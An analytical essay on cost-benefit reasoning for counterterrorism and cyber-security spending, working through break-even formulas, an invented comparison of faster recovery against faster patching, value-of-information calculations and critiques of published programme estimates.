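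Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra security removed 45% of the risk. For attacks costing $100 million each, like a successful version of the failed 2010 car bombing in Times Square, the spending would break even only if there would otherwise be

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. For attacks costing $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 2001, the same formula requires one about every 14 months.

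In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed air marshals cost $180 million. Both protect against hijacking, but by these estimates the doors were more than 200 times as cost-effective. They did not conclude that all security was wasteful. This comparison seems the most relevant of their results for choosing between hardening options. The estimates would have to be enormously wrong to reverse the ranking, while a much smaller error could change whether total spending appears too high.

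Defenders of the spending reply that security deters attacks nobody hears about. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a 2009 RAND paper by Morral and Jackson, argues for counting this benefit. Mueller and Stewart's formula can include deterrence, because an attack that security discourages might otherwise have succeeded. The two sides disagree about how many such attacks there are. In cyber security, deterrence at one company is also worth less to the country because some attackers move on to other targets.

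Another reply is that a terrorist attack could be far worse than any so far. The economist Martin Weitzman made a general version of this argument about climate change in 2009, showing that a heavy enough tail of extreme losses can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Extreme losses do lower the break-even frequency, but even if an attack would cost $5 trillion, the $75 billion a year would break even only if such an attack would succeed about once every 30 years without that spending.

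The Coast Guard adds that attacks cause fear and demoralisation, which are real harms even though it can't measure them. Supporters of any security rule can claim that it prevents these harms. That may be a reason to spend more overall, but it can't help choose between rules unless someone argues that one attack would frighten people much more than another.

In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The review found the department's risk analysis good enough to support decisions only for natural disasters, because nobody had tested whether its other methods were valid and reliable. The council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise the problem, but doubted that the department could multiply them to get a meaningful estimate of the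 risk from attackers who adapt.

TSA, the Coast Guard and CISA all belong to the Department of Homeland Security. TSA's break-even tables don't include a probability of attack, so they avoid the step that the committee criticised most. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge whether a fall of one percentage point is plausible. CISA acknowledged in 2020 that adversaries' actions can't be reliably predicted from past attacks, and that models of an attacker's choices need assumptions that are at least as hard to defend.

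### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and catastrophes

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing the largest catastrophes, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. They think standard cost-benefit analysis justifies more spending even if a government counts only its own citizens alive today. Their case therefore doesn't depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, whom some philosophers cite to defend such spending.

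*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* proposes measures costing up to $400 billion over a decade, and estimates that they could lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 330 million Americans, that reduction would save an average of 330,000 lives. The measures would therefore break even if a life is valued at about $1.2 million. US agencies generally use $10 million or more, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, so the benefit would be several times the cost.

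The reasoning is sound within its limits, and it isn't specific to pandemics or nuclear war. A government that spends up to $10 million to save one life in a road accident should be willing to pay as much per life saved in a rare disaster. But the benefit of reducing the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war is large because so many people are at risk. If a cyberattack would cause $10 billion in losses but kill nobody, cutting its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million a year. That could justify one utility's upgrade but not a national programme.

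The probability matters just as much. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, median estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 ran from about 5% to 41%, so removing a tenth of the risk could be worth from $50 million to $410 million a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could therefore support a modest programme or a large one, depending on whose estimate the government uses.

Shulman and Thornley's argument also depends on the measures working. Their claim that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and there is no better evidence for a similar estimate in cyber security. Attackers can also respond to a defence in ways that a virus or an asteroid can't.

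Most estimates of cyber losses leave out deaths, and counting them could also strengthen the case for cyber defence. If a long regional blackout cost $10 billion in lost output and killed 5,000 people, valuing each life at $10 million would raise the loss to $60 billion. A measure costing $100 million a year would then break even if it prevented one such blackout every 600 years, rather than one every 100 years. Protecting hospitals, water systems and power grids would also rank higher relative to protecting software that mainly supports commerce.

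Counting only the benefits to a country's own citizens lowers the estimated value of repairing software that the whole world uses. If an American programme repairs such software and three-quarters of the averted losses would have fallen abroad, a national analysis counts only a quarter of the benefit. A repair that averts $4 of catastrophic loss worldwide per dollar spent would therefore just break even, and if every government applied this test, each might leave the repair to another.

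## A worked comparison of two hardening options

Official appraisals usually leave out how likely a catastrophe is, how much of the risk a measure removes and how attackers respond, but a full comparison needs all three. All the figures in the comparison below are invented. A real analyst would have to estimate each one, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The catastrophe is a cyberattack that costs $30 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $600 million a year. Option C pays essential operators, such as power and water companies, to recover faster. Option D gets patches for widely used software installed sooner.

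### Where each number would come from

| Input | C: faster recovery | D: faster patching | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack | 2% a year | 2% a year | Loss records, expert elicitation |
| Loss from the attack | $30 billion | $30 billion | Disaster scenarios |
| Effect before displacement | Cuts the loss by 20% | Cuts the chance by 10% | Recovery models for C, field studies for D |
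| Displacement | 10% | 50% | Economic theory, expert elicitation |
| Yearly cost | $50 million | $10 million | Budgets, official cost estimates |

The 2% is at least compatible with the loss record. Johansmeyer's list has one event of $10 billion or more since 2008, a rate of about 6% a year. If the tail exponent is 1, losses of at least $30 billion are a third as likely, or about 2% a year. But this estimate relies on a single event, and the survey medians for a $10 billion worm ranged from 5% to 41%, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

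Recovery models can estimate how much a faster restart would save, but they assume the recovery plan works. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a doctrine by Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) from Estonia's government, companies and universities, includes something close to option C. A state would pick the few functions whose loss would endanger life, the financial system or public order, and rehearse a fallback for each. Officials could also time the rehearsals, which would supply some of the missing data.

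D's 10% is the invented figure used earlier for the share of catastrophic attacks that fast patching prevents. Two trends affect this figure in opposite directions. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took about 100 days to install a patch, whereas over 92% of Microsoft Exchange servers had the relevant patch within 23 days during the 2021 attacks, so fast patching may have less delay left to remove. But Raieste and colleagues report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, so each remaining day of delay is more dangerous.

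Displacement has the weakest evidence. Attackers who find one piece of software patched can look for a flaw in another, so D gets 50%. C's faster recovery is harder to avoid, because attackers would have to choose operators outside the programme, so C gets 10%, meaning the share of its benefit lost because attackers make that switch.

### The ranking and its limits

Each option's return is the expected loss, times the share it removes, times the share of the benefit that survives displacement, divided by the yearly cost:

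C: $600 million × 0.20 × 0.90 = $108 million, and $108 million ÷ $50 million = $2.16 per dollar

D: $600 million × 0.10 × 0.50 = $30 million, and $30 million ÷ $10 million = $3.00 per dollar

D averts more catastrophic loss per dollar, though C averts more than three times as much in total. D's lead per dollar shrinks as displacement rises. D would avert $6 of loss per dollar with no displacement, but only $2.16, the same as C, at 64% displacement. Above 64%, C is better value. An estimate that places displacement somewhere between 50% and 70% is therefore too imprecise to show which option is better value.

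Buying both options removes slightly less expected loss than the sum of their separate effects. C alone leaves 82% of the expected loss, and D leaves 95% of the rest, so together they leave 0.82 × 0.95, or 77.9%. They therefore remove 22.1%, or about $133 million a year, while adding their separate effects would give 23%, or $138 million. The gap is small here because both effects are small. C is still worth adding after D, since it then averts $102.6 million, or $2.05 per dollar.

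A research summary from the American Economic Association describes another reason not to value protections separately. A society that has eliminated one catastrophic threat can accept more risk elsewhere, so it should be willing to pay somewhat less to eliminate the next. This hardly matters for a $30 billion loss, which is about a thousandth of America's yearly output, but it could matter for disasters that threaten a large part of the economy.

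A ranking by return per dollar can also mislead a buyer with a fixed budget. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), a paper on global catastrophic risks, suggests buying the most cost-effective option first, then the next, until the money runs out. A buyer with $50 million would buy D and have $40 million left, which isn't enough for C. D averts $30 million, while C would have averted $108 million. Starting with D makes sense only if the remaining $40 million can avert at least $78 million elsewhere, or $1.95 per dollar.

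The $10 billion threshold doesn't distort the result in this example, because the attack still costs $24 billion when faster recovery works. At a threshold of $25 billion, those attacks would no longer count as catastrophes, and C would appear to avert $540 million a year, or $10.80 per dollar, even though its actual effect would be the same. Barrett recommends testing whether a decision stays the same under different thresholds, and this one changes.

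### When the baseline risk changes the order

As long as both options address the same attack, the attack's probability doesn't affect their ranking, but it does determine whether either is worth buying for its reduction in catastrophic risk alone. D breaks even at a yearly probability of about 0.67% and C at about 0.93%, so between those values only D is worth buying on that basis.

The ranking can change if the options address different attacks. Suppose D protects against a computer worm attack that has a 2% chance of happening each year, while C protects against an attack on power companies that would cost just as much. C ranks above D if the yearly chance of the power attack exceeds about 2.8%.

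An option can also help against several disasters. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance that a faulty software update causes a $30 billion outage. Faster patching doesn't help and might spread the bad update sooner. Faster recovery (C) cuts the loss by 20%, with no displacement because there is no attacker. This averts another $60 million a year in expected losses, which brings C's total to $168 million, or $3.36 per dollar, and moves it ahead of D.

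Barrett found the same kind of reversal when comparing two protections against global catastrophe. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion, and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion. When Barrett counted only asteroids and comets, tracking and deflection lowered the chance of catastrophe about 20 times as much per dollar as food storage. Including nuclear war, which stored food would help people survive, made food storage about 2.5 times as cost-effective as tracking and deflection. Barrett deliberately used simple inputs, but the reversal is a good reason to list every disaster that a recovery measure would help with before comparing it with a narrower measure.

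### What an answer is worth

To estimate the value of information about D's displacement, meaning how much research on it would be worth, suppose the displacement is equally likely to be 30% or 80%. Suppose also that a funder can spend any amount on either option at a constant return per dollar.

| D's displacement | Return on C | Return on D | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.16 | $4.20 | D |
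| 80% | $2.16 | $1.20 | C |
| Average | $2.16 | $2.70 | D |

Without further research, the funder should choose D and expect $2.70 per dollar. If the funder learns the displacement rate first, it will choose D at 30% and C at 80%. The expected return is then the average of $4.20 and $2.16, or $3.18, so learning the rate is worth 48 cents per dollar spent on hardening.

The gain comes entirely from the chance that the research changes the decision. If displacement were equally likely to be 40% or 60%, D would return $3.60 or $2.40. Both are more than C returns, so the funder would buy D either way, and research on displacement would be worth nothing for this choice. Research on the baseline risk would also be worth nothing for this choice if the funder has already decided to buy one of the two options and both address the same attack.

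Real research rarely gives a certain answer. Suppose a study reports which of the two displacement rates is true and is right four times out of five. If it reports 80%, D's expected return is $1.80, less than C's, so the funder should switch to C. If it reports 30%, D's expected return is $3.60, so the funder should stay with D. On average the funder gets $2.88 per dollar, a gain of 18 cents, compared with 48 cents if the study were always right. Such a study might follow what attackers did after a major program was patched unusually fast, and count how many moved on to similar products.

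Barrett expresses the value of information as the most a funder should pay for it, which is the cost at which the overall return falls to what it would have been without research. A funder with $10 million for hardening expects to avert $27 million without research and $31.8 million with a certain answer. It could therefore pay about $1.8 million for the answer, on top of the $10 million, before its overall return fell to $2.70 per dollar. The answer is worth more if the funder will face the same choice every year.

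In the asteroid example, Barrett put the value of perfect information at $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. These amounts are probably rough even if their assumptions hold, because the formula behind them averages a ratio across simulated cases, while the break-even rule requires the ratio of two averages. In the patching example, that formula would give $4 million instead of $1.8 million. The method's main advantage is that it compares only how far each dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't require a dollar value for a life or for civilisation.

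Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* applies similar reasoning to actual asteroid searches, treating their benefit as the expected value of learning their results. The same approach could estimate the value of what mandatory incident reports reveal about attackers' next targets.

### Uncertainty in every input

SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly drawn inputs, to estimate yearly losses. The same method can compare options when many inputs are uncertain, by computing the share of draws in which each option ranks first.

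Suppose D's displacement ranges from 20% to 80% and C's cut to the loss ranges from 10% to 30%, with every value in each range equally likely. The average returns are still $3.00 for D and $2.16 for C. If the two inputs are independent, D has about a 73% chance of returning more than C.

How well C works may well not be independent of how well D works. Capable attackers are better at both getting round patches and sabotaging backups, so if D does badly, C probably does too. If the two were perfectly correlated, D would beat C in every draw. They could also move in opposite directions, for instance if attackers who avoid patched software turn to cruder attacks that are easier to recover from. D would then beat C in only about 65% of draws.

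Correlation between displacement and the baseline risk can also change D's average benefit. Suppose attackers are equally likely to be weak, with a 1% yearly chance of attack and 30% displacement, or strong, with a 3% chance and 70% displacement. The averages are still 2% and 50%, but D now averts an average of $24 million a year instead of $30 million, because it works worst when the risk is highest. Its return falls to $2.40 per dollar, barely ahead of C.

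Halstead and Righetti warn that a model with more inputs is more likely to have correlated inputs, which amplify its errors. They favour simple models for this reason, and because each assumption's effect is easier to see. The exact shape of the distributions seems to matter less. When they switched between two standard shapes in their worm model, median expected damage typically changed by less than 20%.

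*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* prefers Bayesian networks partly because Monte Carlo simulations typically need historical data to set their distributions. Experts can supply the ranges instead, but then "D wins 73% of draws" describes what those experts believe, and running more draws doesn't make their beliefs more accurate.

With robust decision methods, an analyst doesn't have to estimate how likely each assumption is. The analyst looks for an option that does acceptably well under many different assumptions, even if it isn't the best under the most likely one. The table shows the return per dollar under five sets of assumptions.

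| Assumptions | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2.16 | $3.00 |
| D's displacement is 80% | $2.16 | $1.20 |
| C cuts the loss by only 10% | $1.08 | $3.00 |
| Chance of the attack is 1% | $1.08 | $1.50 |
| Chance is 1% and D's displacement is 80% | $1.08 | $0.60 |

C returns at least its cost in every row, while D loses money in the last one, so a funder that must never lose money would choose C. Another common rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between what an option returns and what the best option would have returned. This rule favours D, whose largest regret is $0.96, when displacement is high. C's is $1.92, when recovery works less well than expected. Putting two-thirds of the money into D and one-third into C lowers the largest regret to $0.64.

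So robust methods still require judgement, because someone has to choose the rule and the rows. If a sixth row combined a 1% chance of attack with disappointing recovery, C would return only 54 cents and would no longer be the safe choice.

### The objection of false precision

A figure such as $2.16 looks like a measurement but is a product of guesses, which is why many people distrust calculations like these. Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can convey more confidence than the evidence deserves, and that people may give them too much weight. They still prefer to have them, because the main alternative is intuition, whose biases are harder to see.

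Advisers who put a number on displacement can also tell whether a disagreement matters. If one calls displacement "moderate" and another calls it "considerable", nobody can tell whether they disagree. If they say 50% and 70%, they are on opposite sides of 64%, where the recommendation changes, and they should settle the displacement estimate before arguing about anything else. Two advisers who say 20% and 50% disagree more but would recommend the same option.

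Giving ranges is a common remedy, and it helps. *Toward Risk Thresholds* argues that probability distributions guard against the overconfidence of single figures. But a range can also be falsely precise. The evidence that D's displacement is between 20% and 80% is no better than the evidence that it is about 50%.

The objection is correct for a gap this small. D's return is only 1.4 times C's, so the difference between $3.00 and $2.16 shouldn't count as a finding. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* argues that cost-benefit analysis can reach firm conclusions despite huge uncertainty if the benefits exceed the costs by many orders of magnitude. That seems right, but C and D are too close for it to help here.

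The 64% switching point is easier to defend because it doesn't require a best guess about displacement, but it still depends on the other inputs. If faster recovery cut the loss by 30%, the switching point would fall to 46%, and C would have the higher return on the original figures. A useful report would therefore give the switching points for the main inputs as well as the returns.

Someone who wants to sell patching software can choose a displacement of 30% to produce an impressive return. But critics can find and change that assumption in a published calculation, which is much harder to do in a persuasive paragraph.

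### Published estimates for real programmes

Published estimates for real programmes seldom separate catastrophic loss from routine harm. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, reports that CISA has sent more than 4,300 early warnings to organisations with ransomware intruders in their networks, potentially preventing $9 billion in damage. Recipients have included energy, health and water organisations, according to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023). The total is close to the $10 billion threshold, but it averages only about $2.1 million per warning. The programme may be excellent at reducing routine harm, though the $9 billion figure would need a deduction for warnings that came too late and gangs that attacked someone else instead.

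HM Treasury's *The Value of Resilience* says average costs give only a partial view in finance too, because a few severe incidents account for a disproportionate share of ransomware losses. It cites KPMG modelling that puts a large financial firm's 1-in-100 loss at close to £466 million. Even that is far below $10 billion, so a firm that plans for its own worst case may still be planning for a loss that is routine at the national scale.

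Research funders sometimes compare grants with each other instead of estimating losses. Coefficient Giving, which advises philanthropists, says it can typically recommend opportunities in AI safety and security that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of its largest funding partner, Good Ventures. That ratio may help a donor choose among grants, but it can't be compared with C or D unless someone estimates how much loss the marginal grant averts.

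*The Great Refactor*, written by Bradley and Sastry for the US think tank IFP, makes a proposal detailed enough to test. It proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code (public code that many products reuse) in Rust, a programming language that prevents most errors in how software uses memory. The programme would cost about $100 million over five years and save about $2 billion, or $20 for each dollar spent.

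The $2 billion savings estimate assumes that 70% of flaws are memory errors, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Preventing one memory flaw then saves $3,000 plus 0.5% of $4.8 million, or $27,000. For the savings to reach $2 billion, the code must contain about 74,000 memory flaws, or about 106,000 flaws of all kinds. That is about one flaw per 1,000 lines, and the estimated savings are proportional to this rate.

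Most of the saving comes from preventing about 370 non-catastrophic incidents at $4.8 million each, a total of $1.8 billion. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to shift to other kinds of flaw and call the installation of updates a bottleneck, but the estimate makes no deduction for either. If half of users adopted the new code and half of the blocked attacks moved elsewhere, the saving on incidents would fall to about $440 million, still more than four times the cost.

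The catastrophic benefit needs a separate calculation, again with invented inputs. Start with the same $600 million of expected loss. Suppose 10% of catastrophic attacks would go through the code in question and 70% of those would use memory flaws. With half of users adopting the new code and 50% displacement, the programme removes

10% × 70% × 50% × 50% = 1.75%

of the expected loss, or $10.5 million a year. If the benefits last ten years, the cost is $10 million a year and the return is $1.05 per dollar. That is far below the published $20, and below both C and D. With full adoption it would be $2.10, and with half adoption and 80% displacement it would be 42 cents.

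The 10% share is the hardest of these inputs to defend. Bradley and Sastry cite Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed as memory flaws that did billions of dollars of damage. But Slammer and WannaCry attacked Microsoft products, which this programme wouldn't have rewritten. Heartbleed was in an open-source library, and they estimate that it cost at least $500 million to clean up. Adoption is easier to influence. About a tenth of the proposed budget goes to grants for the people who maintain the code. Doubling adoption would double the return, so a larger share for these grants might be worthwhile.

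A much bigger proposal, IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), would spend $2.4 billion over three years on using AI to find and fix flaws and on tools for defenders of critical infrastructure. It describes the return as very positive if the money made "even a small dent" in preparedness. This is plausible for routine harm. IFP puts the cost of cyber incidents in American health care alone at over $15 billion in 2023, and a 5% cut in that would nearly cover the programme's $800 million a year. A small dent would not be enough for the catastrophe in the example, because even if the benefits lasted ten years, the programme would have to remove 40% of the $600 million annual expected loss in each of those years to break even.

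Costs can be as uncertain as benefits. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *patching all security relevant open source software*, gives a rough median cost of $1.9 billion for fixing the open-source software that the internet depends on, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. If this work removed 10% of the example's expected loss for ten years, it would avert $600 million. Each dollar spent would avert about $19 of loss at the low cost, 32 cents at the median and less than half a cent at the high one. A funder should probably pay for a trial on a few libraries first, because a trial can measure the cost per fix.
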